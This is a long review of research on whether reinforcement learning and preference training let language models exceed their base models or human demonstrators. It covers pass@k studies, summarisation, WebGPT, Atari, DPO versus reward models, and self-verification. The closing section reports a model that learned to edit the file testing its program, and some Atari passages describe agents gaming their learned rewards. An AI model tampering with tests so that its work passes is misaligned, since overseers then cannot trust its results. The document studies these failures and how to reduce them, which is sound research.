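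In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs raised pass@k at every k.

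A base model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also tested the models on code, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

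*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), however, argues that guessing distorts the comparison. When it counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. This is a serious objection to the mathematics results, since Yue and colleagues could check only a few solutions by hand, but a weaker objection to the code results.

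Other studies support the sharpening view:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.
- Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one.

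*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from to find where the gains in pass@1 came from. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning. When they often reached the length limit before answering, most of the change came from how often the trained model finished within the limit. When length was not a problem, the trained models were right more often on problems that the starting models could already solve. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, then subtracted the problems for which the reverse was true. Newly solved problems, counted this way, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

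That number is small even though the test was generous, since a model that fails eight times may well succeed on the twentieth attempt. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% held up when he resampled or read the answers. But the starting models had already learned to reason from stronger models, and all 20 trained models had practised on competition mathematics that their starting models could often solve, so the trained models may have had little left to learn.

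Several teams built artificial tasks to control what a model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in pairs it had never practised and in chains of more than two. Training it to predict the next token on the same data produced neither result.

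Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They taught one small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, another by working backwards from the result, and a third by working either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. No model invented a method it hadn't been taught.

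This disagreement is partly about words. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains of familiar steps as an improvement to an existing method, while Yuan and colleagues call the ability to build such chains a new skill. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the base model has the individual steps and some weak links between them, and reinforcement learning assembles these into complete procedures.

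For long tasks, making each step more reliable can have much the same effect as adding a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will succeed about once in 24. The base model would almost never have solved a 30-step problem and earned a reward, but it could have learned the steps on shorter problems.

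Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the difficulty of the practice problems. They pretrained small models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they instead trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain. The model also needed some familiarity with the subject matter. Reinforcement learning could build on basic problems set in a new context if they made up 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

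These models had 100 million parameters and solved generated problems, so the thresholds may differ for large models. But the results may explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion on standard mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well.

Reinforcement learning may extend a model's abilities more on tasks that involve using tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of times a model could interact with its environment per attempt. The trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and Shao attribute this to some tasks requiring a sequence of actions that the base model can't put together, however many times it starts again.

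## Have preference-trained models beaten the people they learned from?

In theory, training on rankings can make a model better than its demonstrators. Several teams tested this directly between 2018 and 2021, with models that are now obsolete. Their experiments are still useful because each team knew whose work its model had learned from and could compare the model's output with that work. Current models learn from many groups of people and in several ways, which makes the comparison much harder.

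### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues began with about three million Reddit posts with summaries by their posters. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly so that length would matter less when people compared summaries. They trained models to imitate these summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own.

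Human evaluators preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summary to the poster's 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The larger feedback-trained model reached about 70%.

Length explains some of this, because the feedback-trained models wrote summaries close to the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for length, the team fitted a formula that predicted labellers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's estimated win rate fell to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over an imitation model of the same size.

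Low-temperature sampling does not explain the result. The team sampled from every model at temperature 0 because they had found that this worked best, so the imitation models already had any benefit that comes from dropping rare mistakes. Labellers scored summaries out of 7. They gave full marks to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model and 23% of those by the posters, about what one would expect if the model copied the posters fairly well. They gave full marks to 45% of the feedback-trained model's summaries.

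A more serious objection is that the posters were easy to beat. They never saw the labellers' instructions, which gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. Training on comparisons fitted the model to these criteria, and labellers then judged its summaries by the same criteria. A careful writer with the same instructions might have done much better than the posters.

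In a fairer test, the labellers would have spent as many hours writing summaries as they spent comparing them, and the team would have trained an imitation model on what they wrote. Stiennon and colleagues say this would have been prohibitively expensive, since the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. Their result therefore shows that a model can beat the people whose summaries it copied, but not that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

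Their work on news articles shows that beating a human reference can mean very little. The standard dataset pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published. Labellers gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to summaries that copied the article's first three sentences. Most of the difference came from length, but the copied sentences would still have scored 5.68 if they had been as long as the highlights.

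The team checked whether the labellers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 sampled comparisons, labellers preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of these 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article. The labellers had judged reasonably, but the highlights were never meant to be stand-alone summaries, so a program that copies three sentences can surpass human demonstrations of this kind.

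The news articles are also some evidence for preference training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, which had learned only from Reddit posts and comparisons of their summaries, summarised news almost as well as an imitation model of the same size trained on the highlights, and it used about half as many tokens. So it had learned something more general than how to avoid the typical faults of Reddit posters. The highlights weren't very good, though, so a model trained to imitate them is fairly easy to match.

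### Answers from web research

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a fair test because its demonstrators and raters followed very similar instructions. The team gave GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, a text-only web browser. The model could use it to search, follow links and quote passages before writing a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

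Contractors used the same browser, with an easier-to-use interface, to produce about 6,000 demonstrations. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, each between two answers with their own references. The instructions for both jobs called for relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy sources.

The best system used best-of-n rather than reinforcement learning. The imitation model researched and answered each question 64 times, and a reward model picked one answer. Raters preferred the chosen answer to a demonstrator's 56% of the time and to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time.

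We can use these two results to estimate how the imitation model would have done against the demonstrators. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and a 56% win rate to a lead of 0.24. The imitation model is therefore about 0.51 points below the demonstrators and would beat them about 37% of the time. If this estimate is right, picking the best of 64 outputs more than made up for the imitation model's shortfall.

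Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback is essential, since they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50%. They add that imitation still might, by producing less noisy answers than people do, an effect that let some chess models beat the players they had copied. The estimate of 37% suggests that this effect was too weak to matter much here, even though the team had tuned the imitation model's sampling temperature and length of training. That tuning closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning, so comparing against an untuned imitation model would have made preference training look better than it was.

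The comparison is also unequal because the model made 64 attempts at each question and the reward model chose one, while the demonstrator wrote only one answer. When the team instead used reinforcement learning and took a single answer, raters preferred it to the imitation model's 58% of the time. By the same calculation as before, this model would win about 45% of the time against the demonstrators, so with one attempt each, the people would probably have stayed slightly ahead.

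The paper's results also allow a rough version of the test that was too expensive for the summarisation team. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points. The paper's reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons, and the rest were kept for evaluation. If contractors had written 16,000 more demonstrations instead, and the trend had continued, the new imitation model would have beaten the old one about 56% of the time, close to the 58% from reinforcement learning. The comparisons did clearly better only when the reward model could choose among many answers. But researching and writing an answer presumably takes longer than comparing two, so the same number of hours would have produced fewer than 16,000 demonstrations.

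It is also unclear what made the chosen answers better. Nakano and colleagues report that they were about as accurate as the demonstrators' answers, so their advantage was probably in coherence or general usefulness. The researchers also report that labellers found it hard to spot subtle invented claims, so the two sets of answers may not have been equally accurate.

Raters preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers by a wider margin, 69% to 31%. For this test, the team removed the citations and gave newly hired contractors only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider this result less meaningful than the comparison with demonstrators, partly because many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers.

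The system did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 without the browser but worse than people. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suspect such failures happen because the questions differ from those it trained on. Its lead over the demonstrators may not extend far beyond the kind of question the raters had seen.

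### Atari games

In both text experiments, "better" means that raters preferred the output. Video games avoid this problem because they keep score.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had an expert game tester play nine games for three to nine rounds each. An agent first learned to imitate the expert. It then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of its own play, with each clip less than two seconds long. It beat an agent trained by imitation alone in seven games, and the team describes its play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman.

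The table compares the expert with this agent and with one that learned from the same demonstrations plus the real game score.

| Game | Expert's average | Expert's best | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
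| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent that learned from comparisons also narrowly beat the expert's best score in Breakout. In the other six games, it scored below the expert's average, often far below. In five of those six, the agent trained on the real score also fell below that average, so the learning algorithm couldn't have matched the expert even with perfect feedback.

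The game Seaquest shows a weakness of comparisons. The player controls a submarine and earns many points by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so a lead of 1 point looks the same as a lead of 90. The agent trained on comparisons kept shooting enemies and never learned to surface.

All the scores in the table come from simulated comparisons, in which a program that could read the game score chose the better clip. They are a good test of whether comparisons can lift an agent above a demonstrator, but not of whether people can make the right comparisons. When contractors made the comparisons, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. The agent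 sometimes learned to drop the ball, because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted.

Enduro best supports the argument that preference training can surpass human demonstrations, because it is the only game in which agents beat the expert in every set-up the team tried. The expert played it poorly, and the demonstrations lowered the agent's score. An agent that learned only from simulated comparisons scored 1,600, compared with 1,200 for one that had also seen the expert play.

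Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for a ranking of the demonstrations themselves, with no further feedback during training. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The usual methods find a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so an agent that pursues it ends up copying them. Their method, T-REX, finds a reward that explains the ranking. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make any behaviour optimal but can't explain why one demonstration ranks above another.

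Suppose the demonstrations show a robot crawling at various speeds, and the faster demonstrations rank higher. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, and an agent trained to maximize it can go faster than any of the demonstrations. Something like this happened with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, and the trained agent covered 46.9 with a similar but faster crawl.

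On Atari, T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, or 66 comparisons. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. An imitation method that learned from the same demonstrations scored below their average in every game.

These demonstrations came from partly trained agents rather than people, and Brown and colleagues deliberately made them weak. They estimate that the expert's demonstrations in the earlier Atari study were on average 38 times better. The two studies share seven games, and T-REX passed the expert's best score in only one of them, Breakout. Its scores are also the best of three training runs. So the experiment shows that an agent can do much better than poor demonstrations, which is easier than beating good ones.

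Two further experiments brought people in. In one, T-REX learned from games played by human novices, ranked by their real scores. It beat the best novice in three of five games:

- In Q\*bert it scored 6,869 and the best novice 875.
- In Space Invaders it scored 1,092 and the best novice 470.
- In Video Pinball it scored about 20,000 and the best novice 4,210.

It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, both of which involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals.

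In the other experiment, crowd workers ranked the partly trained agents' play by voting on pairs of videos. Using these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. The workers' rankings were right on 88% of pairs in Breakout and 63% in Beam Rider, and in both games the agent more than doubled the best demonstration's score. In Enduro they were right on only 59%, and the agent scored almost nothing. This fits the earlier arithmetic for noisy judges. However, the argument is about people doing both the playing and the ranking, and neither experiment tested that.

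Beating a demonstration doesn't prove that the agent learned what made the demonstration good. In Q\*bert, the reward that T-REX inferred from the partly trained agents' play was a poor guide to the real score. The agent still scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. An agent can find such a trick by chance while exploring a game, and a poor reward may happen to favour it.

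### Llama 2 and its annotators

*Llama 2* hypothesizes that RLHF is the reason language models write so well, surpassing human annotators in some tasks, and cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in support. But *From Conversation to Automation* (2025) lists that study among research in which language models outperformed crowd workers at annotation, such as labelling a text's topic, stance or relevance to a question. Annotation is a different skill from writing, so a model can outperform crowd workers at it without writing better than they do.

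Meta's team did compare its annotators' writing with a model's, but the model had not yet received any preference training. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, the team examined 180 examples by hand and found that the imitation model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. This surprised the team, which then put more of the annotators' effort into comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million of them.

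This decision made sense if more demonstrations would mostly have taught the model to write as well as it already did. The finding fits the averaging argument about imitation, but it doesn't show how far the model surpassed the annotators after training on comparisons.

### Professional work and fiction since 2025

More recent studies compare much stronger models with much more skilled people. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, gives models tasks from professional occupations, such as preparing the profit-and-loss accounts of a music tour. Experts from the relevant industry compare the model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which.

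Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The experts judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better, and preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of cases. *GDPval* counts ties as successes for the model. Counting each tie as half a win, as *WebGPT* did, would lower Claude's score by half the share of ties.

The model did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting, which may not matter to someone who needs accurate accounts. The experts could also sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

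These results are now out of date. OpenAI's models had improved at a roughly steady rate on *GDPval*, and newer models probably do better. But a newer score is comparable only if experts did the grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses *GDPval* tasks to measure the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, but its grader is an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The AI grader agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons that both had judged, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 84%.

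Even if a model clearly beat the professionals in *GDPval*, that would not settle whether preference training can surpass demonstrations. *GDPval* compares models with professionals in general, not with the people whose demonstrations the models learned from. It also tests finished models, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of other improvements made since 2021. Developers have since used larger models, more and better text for pretraining, demonstrations by specialists, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and many models now reason at length before they answer. Measuring what preference comparisons contribute would require training the same model with and without them, as in the summarisation and web-research experiments.

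*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared fiction by writers with postgraduate training in creative writing with fiction by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and readers didn't know the source of each passage. The readers included 28 people with the same postgraduate training and a group of college-educated general readers.

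After the team fine-tuned a model on the books of the author in question, both groups preferred the AI passages to the expert writers', and the general readers did so by a wider margin. Automatic detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

Developers train commercial chatbots on preferences, but the team added fine-tuning on an author's books, which is a form of imitation, so the result isn't clear evidence that preference training lets AI surpass expert writers. The fine-tuned models had learned from the award-winning authors and beat other people who were trying to sound like those authors, so the result also doesn't show a model beating its demonstrators.

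## Is it easier to learn to judge than to learn to write?

People made many of the judgements in these experiments, but the reward model also has to learn to judge from a limited number of comparisons. If a model learns to judge more easily than it learns to write, training through a reward model has an advantage even when people don't find judging easier than writing.

Many studies have found that training a reward model on preference comparisons, then using it to score a language model's new outputs, produces better models than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons directly. It isn't obvious why the reward model should help. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), it contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons, and it may lose some. Sampling new outputs adds no information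 about people's preferences either, because the same reward model scores them.

### Two routes that should lead to the same model

DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. If π₀ is the starting model and π the model in training, the score of an output y is

$$r_\pi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predicted preferences. Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of output A and halved that of output B. A's score is then higher than B's by log 4, or about 1.39, and the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the model's probabilities until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

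Now suppose a developer trains a separate reward model that can represent exactly the same set of scores. Given the same comparisons, it will settle on the same best fit. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), which gives

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_\pi(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \pi(y)$$

This is the model that DPO had already found. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes are equivalent for any number of comparisons, as long as each stage of training finds its exact optimum and the language model can represent the solution.

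They then tested whether this holds in practice, using the Reddit posts and human comparisons from the summarisation study. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the DPO model started from the same imitation model and learned from the same comparisons. For the longer route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked. Both routes used the same training algorithm and settings, so only the data differed.

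The longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about that size when the team used smaller fractions of the comparisons. The reward model could also improve a model that DPO had already trained on those comparisons, and it did better than a second pass of ordinary DPO over the data. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the better summaries, but the longer route also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

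### Why a judge may be simpler than a writer

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well, and that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. They compare the two tasks to checking a route through a maze and finding one. Checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

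A reward model reads a finished summary. A language model chooses one token at a time, so it has to take into account how good the summary could still become after each choice. In the simplest case, with β = 1 and no preference among outputs at the start, the value of adding token a to the text s so far is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum covers every summary that begins this way. Even if r is simple, Q may be complicated, and the language model's next-token probabilities have to encode Q. DPO learns Q directly from the comparisons, while the longer route learns r first and then uses reinforcement learning to work out Q.

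This would explain why training a judge first can help even though it adds no information. Many possible writers fit a limited set of comparisons. If the network tends to find simple judges, reinforcement learning only has to consider the writers that are best according to some simple judge, whereas DPO has to search among all of them. With unlimited comparisons, the data alone would determine the best writer, and the advantage should disappear. The gap didn't shrink as Swamy and colleagues added data, so they infer that the dataset was still far too small for this. The result is consistent with their account but is only weak evidence for it.

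Comparing reward models of different sizes gives better evidence. When the team used best-of-n, a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. We would expect this if judging summaries takes relatively little capacity. At equal size, reward models also predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than language models fitted to the same comparisons.

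Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations, including that the longer route works because it gives the model more examples to train on. When they nearly tripled the number of posts for which they sampled new summaries, the win rate barely rose.

### Tasks where judging is no simpler

If the gap exists because judging is simpler than writing, it should disappear on a task where judging is as complicated as writing. The team built two such tasks.

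In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Writing two words takes little planning, so it should be about as easy as judging them. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training examples. Training through a reward model improved the DPO model's win rate by about 1 point at most.

In the other, the team kept summaries at their usual length but scored them by ROUGE-L instead, which measures how many of a summary's words also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary. The reward model is given only the post and the summary, so to predict this score accurately it would have to memorise the reference for each post. But a model that had memorised the references could also write them out. Here the longer route gave no improvement. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model could still improve.

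These results count against the idea that sampling new outputs and training on them is useful in itself, because that benefit should have appeared here too. They are weaker evidence that relative simplicity is the cause. Two-word summaries may vary so little that the best and worst of 25 are nearly the same, which would leave little to learn from. And a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would be useless whether or not writing was equally hard. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation survived their attempts to refute it better than the others did.

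The study also compares two uses of comparisons, not comparisons with demonstrations.

### Learning from solutions or from marks

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares demonstrations with judgements, although the judgements are marks for correctness rather than people's preferences. One learner receives n correct solutions from an expert and copies them. The other writes n solutions itself and receives a mark for each.

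The marks reward speed as well as correctness. A model may use up to H tokens on a problem, and once it reaches the right answer it earns a point for every token left. If H is 1,000, a solution that reaches the answer after 300 tokens earns about 700 points.

Setlur and colleagues prove that every method of copying has cases where it falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to H/√n. A simple method that trains a checker on the marks, then trains the model to satisfy the checker, falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the data halves the first amount and cuts the second to a quarter. If H and n are both 10,000, H/√n is 100 and H/n is 1.

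The proof applies only when correct solutions vary widely in how long they take. An expert's solutions then include both direct and roundabout routes. A learner that copies them has to use its data to reproduce that mixture, without being told which routes are better, which is the information the marks provide. In experiments on mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, copying likewise did worse when the starting model's solutions were more varied.

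The proof also requires that the starting model have a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its average. This is a version of the coverage condition for best-of-n. If a model never solves a problem, it can't learn how from marks, but it might from a worked solution. Setlur and colleagues also assume that the expert behaves fairly similarly to the starting model, because models are hard to train on solutions very unlike their own. So the theorem doesn't cover an expert who can do things the model can't, the case where demonstrations should be most valuable.

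Unlike Swamy and colleagues, they don't assume that judging is easier to learn than solving. Their result gives a separate reason to prefer judgements, because the learner can see from a mark what matters about a solution but has to guess it from a demonstration. The theorem also compares equal numbers of solutions and marks. If marking a solution costs less than writing one, a fixed budget would buy more marks than solutions, and the advantage of judgements would be larger.

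### Do models judge better than they write?

If judging is easier for models than writing, a model should be able to improve by judging its own work. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this by having a model answer a question many times and then check its own answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of those it approves are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever the model is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, so even a poor judge can have a positive gap.

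Google researchers had already found that, on tasks without a single right answer, a language model can improve using judgments from a model no larger than itself. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced the human raters in preference training with a language model. They started with a version of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study, that had learned to imitate the Reddit summaries. After they trained it further on comparisons by a much larger model, human evaluators preferred its summaries to the imitation model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% when humans made the comparisons. When the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, the figure was still 68%.

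The small labeller agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of pairs, even though the raters had been confident about these pairs. In the earlier bell-curve model, a judge who is right that often has a ρ of about 0.39, which is enough to gain 0.69 standard deviations from 16 samples. That estimate is probably too high, since agreement would be lower on closer pairs, but it shows why a weak labeller can still improve the writer.

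The writer and the small labeller were the same size but were trained differently, so this was not quite a model improving itself. Lee and colleagues came closer on helpful dialogue, using the same model as the starting writer and the judge. During reinforcement learning, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, with no separate reward model. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 66% of the time.

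Song and colleagues found more mixed results on questions with right answers. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most ways of checking their work. Medium and large models gained, at least when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The gain, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining computation.

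The table shows results for three Qwen-2 models on two other tasks. The factual questions test general knowledge, and the sudoku puzzles use a 4 × 4 grid. Gains are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy | Gain from self-checking | Sudoku: accuracy | Gain from self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
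| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking their own answers hardly helps models of any size with factual questions. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that has learned a fact can already state it, while one that hasn't learned it has little to check an answer against.

The sudoku results are more surprising because only the largest models benefited, even though checking a completed grid for repeated numbers is much simpler than solving the puzzle. The 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of mathematics being checked in their pretraining text but very little sudoku. If so, a particular model may be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle, because checking is also a skill that models have to learn.

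A model also can't keep improving this way. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Large models stopped improving about as quickly as small ones. The models also produced less varied answers, perhaps because they rejected rare but correct ones. Fresh human comparisons add new information at each round that a model's judgments of its own work don't provide.

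The models in this study are old, and current ones can presumably check many things that these could not. But the explanation for the factual result applies to models of any strength.

Several judges together can do better than one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question repeatedly, then combined the verdicts of 33 other reward models and language models to choose an answer. Their method, Weaver, raised accuracy on reasoning and mathematics by 14.5 percentage points over taking a single answer.

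They use "generation-verification gap" in almost the opposite sense to Song and colleagues. They define it as the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share for which the judges choose a right one. If the samples contain a right answer to 90% of questions and the judges choose one for 70%, the gap is 20 points. A large gap therefore means that judging has failed, whereas in *Mind the Gap* it means that judging has worked.

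Weaver's judges varied greatly in quality, and averaging their scores equally gave the bad ones too much influence. With plenty of marked answers, the team could learn how much weight to give each judge, which improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points over equal weights. Weaver estimates the weights with very few marked answers, from how often the judges agree with one another. This assumes that, given whether an answer is right, the judges' errors are unrelated, so a shared misconception could cause errors in Weaver as it would in a majority vote.

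The team then trained a single judge with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept nearly all of Weaver's accuracy, despite being about 175 times smaller than the model whose answers it was choosing between. This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a good judge can be small, although this one learned from much larger judges.

### What demonstrations add to a correctness check

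A program that passes all its tests can still be poor work. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty Python programs. They had 22,000 examples, each with a human fix and a set of tests. People usually fix a bug by changing only a few tokens, which makes the change easy for another programmer to follow.

When the team used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model only for passing the tests, it became more accurate but learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. When they trained it to imitate human fixes instead, it made small changes, as people do, but was hardly any better at removing the bug. The human fixes may have been harder to learn from because they didn't include the reasoning behind them.

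The team's own method, VARL, uses the demonstrations to train a judge. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell human fixes from the first model's. If D(y) is the probability it gives that fix y came from a person, the reward is

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} D(y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model is rewarded only for fixes that pass the tests, and the reward is larger when the discriminator judges a fix to be human-written. The discriminator keeps training alongside the model, so it can learn to detect new habits that distinguish the model's fixes from human ones. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as when the reward was based on the tests alone, and the size of the changes closely matched that of human fixes.

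Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding the model with the discriminator's score alone. The model made small changes but did not become more accurate. The discriminator had learned what a human fix looks like but not whether it works, even though every human fix it saw was meant to be correct. So a judge isn't automatically easy to learn, and in this case the style of a good repair was much easier to learn from the demonstrations than its correctness.

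Demonstrations can also help when the check is faulty. In another task, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a program, but it could also edit the file that tested the program. Training on the test result alone taught it to tamper with the file. With a KL penalty, the model still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength the team tried. VARL reduced cheating to about 1% and raised real accuracy from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from another AI model, o4-mini, and one in ten of them also involved cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became much more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, the discriminator began to use it to identify the model's answers.

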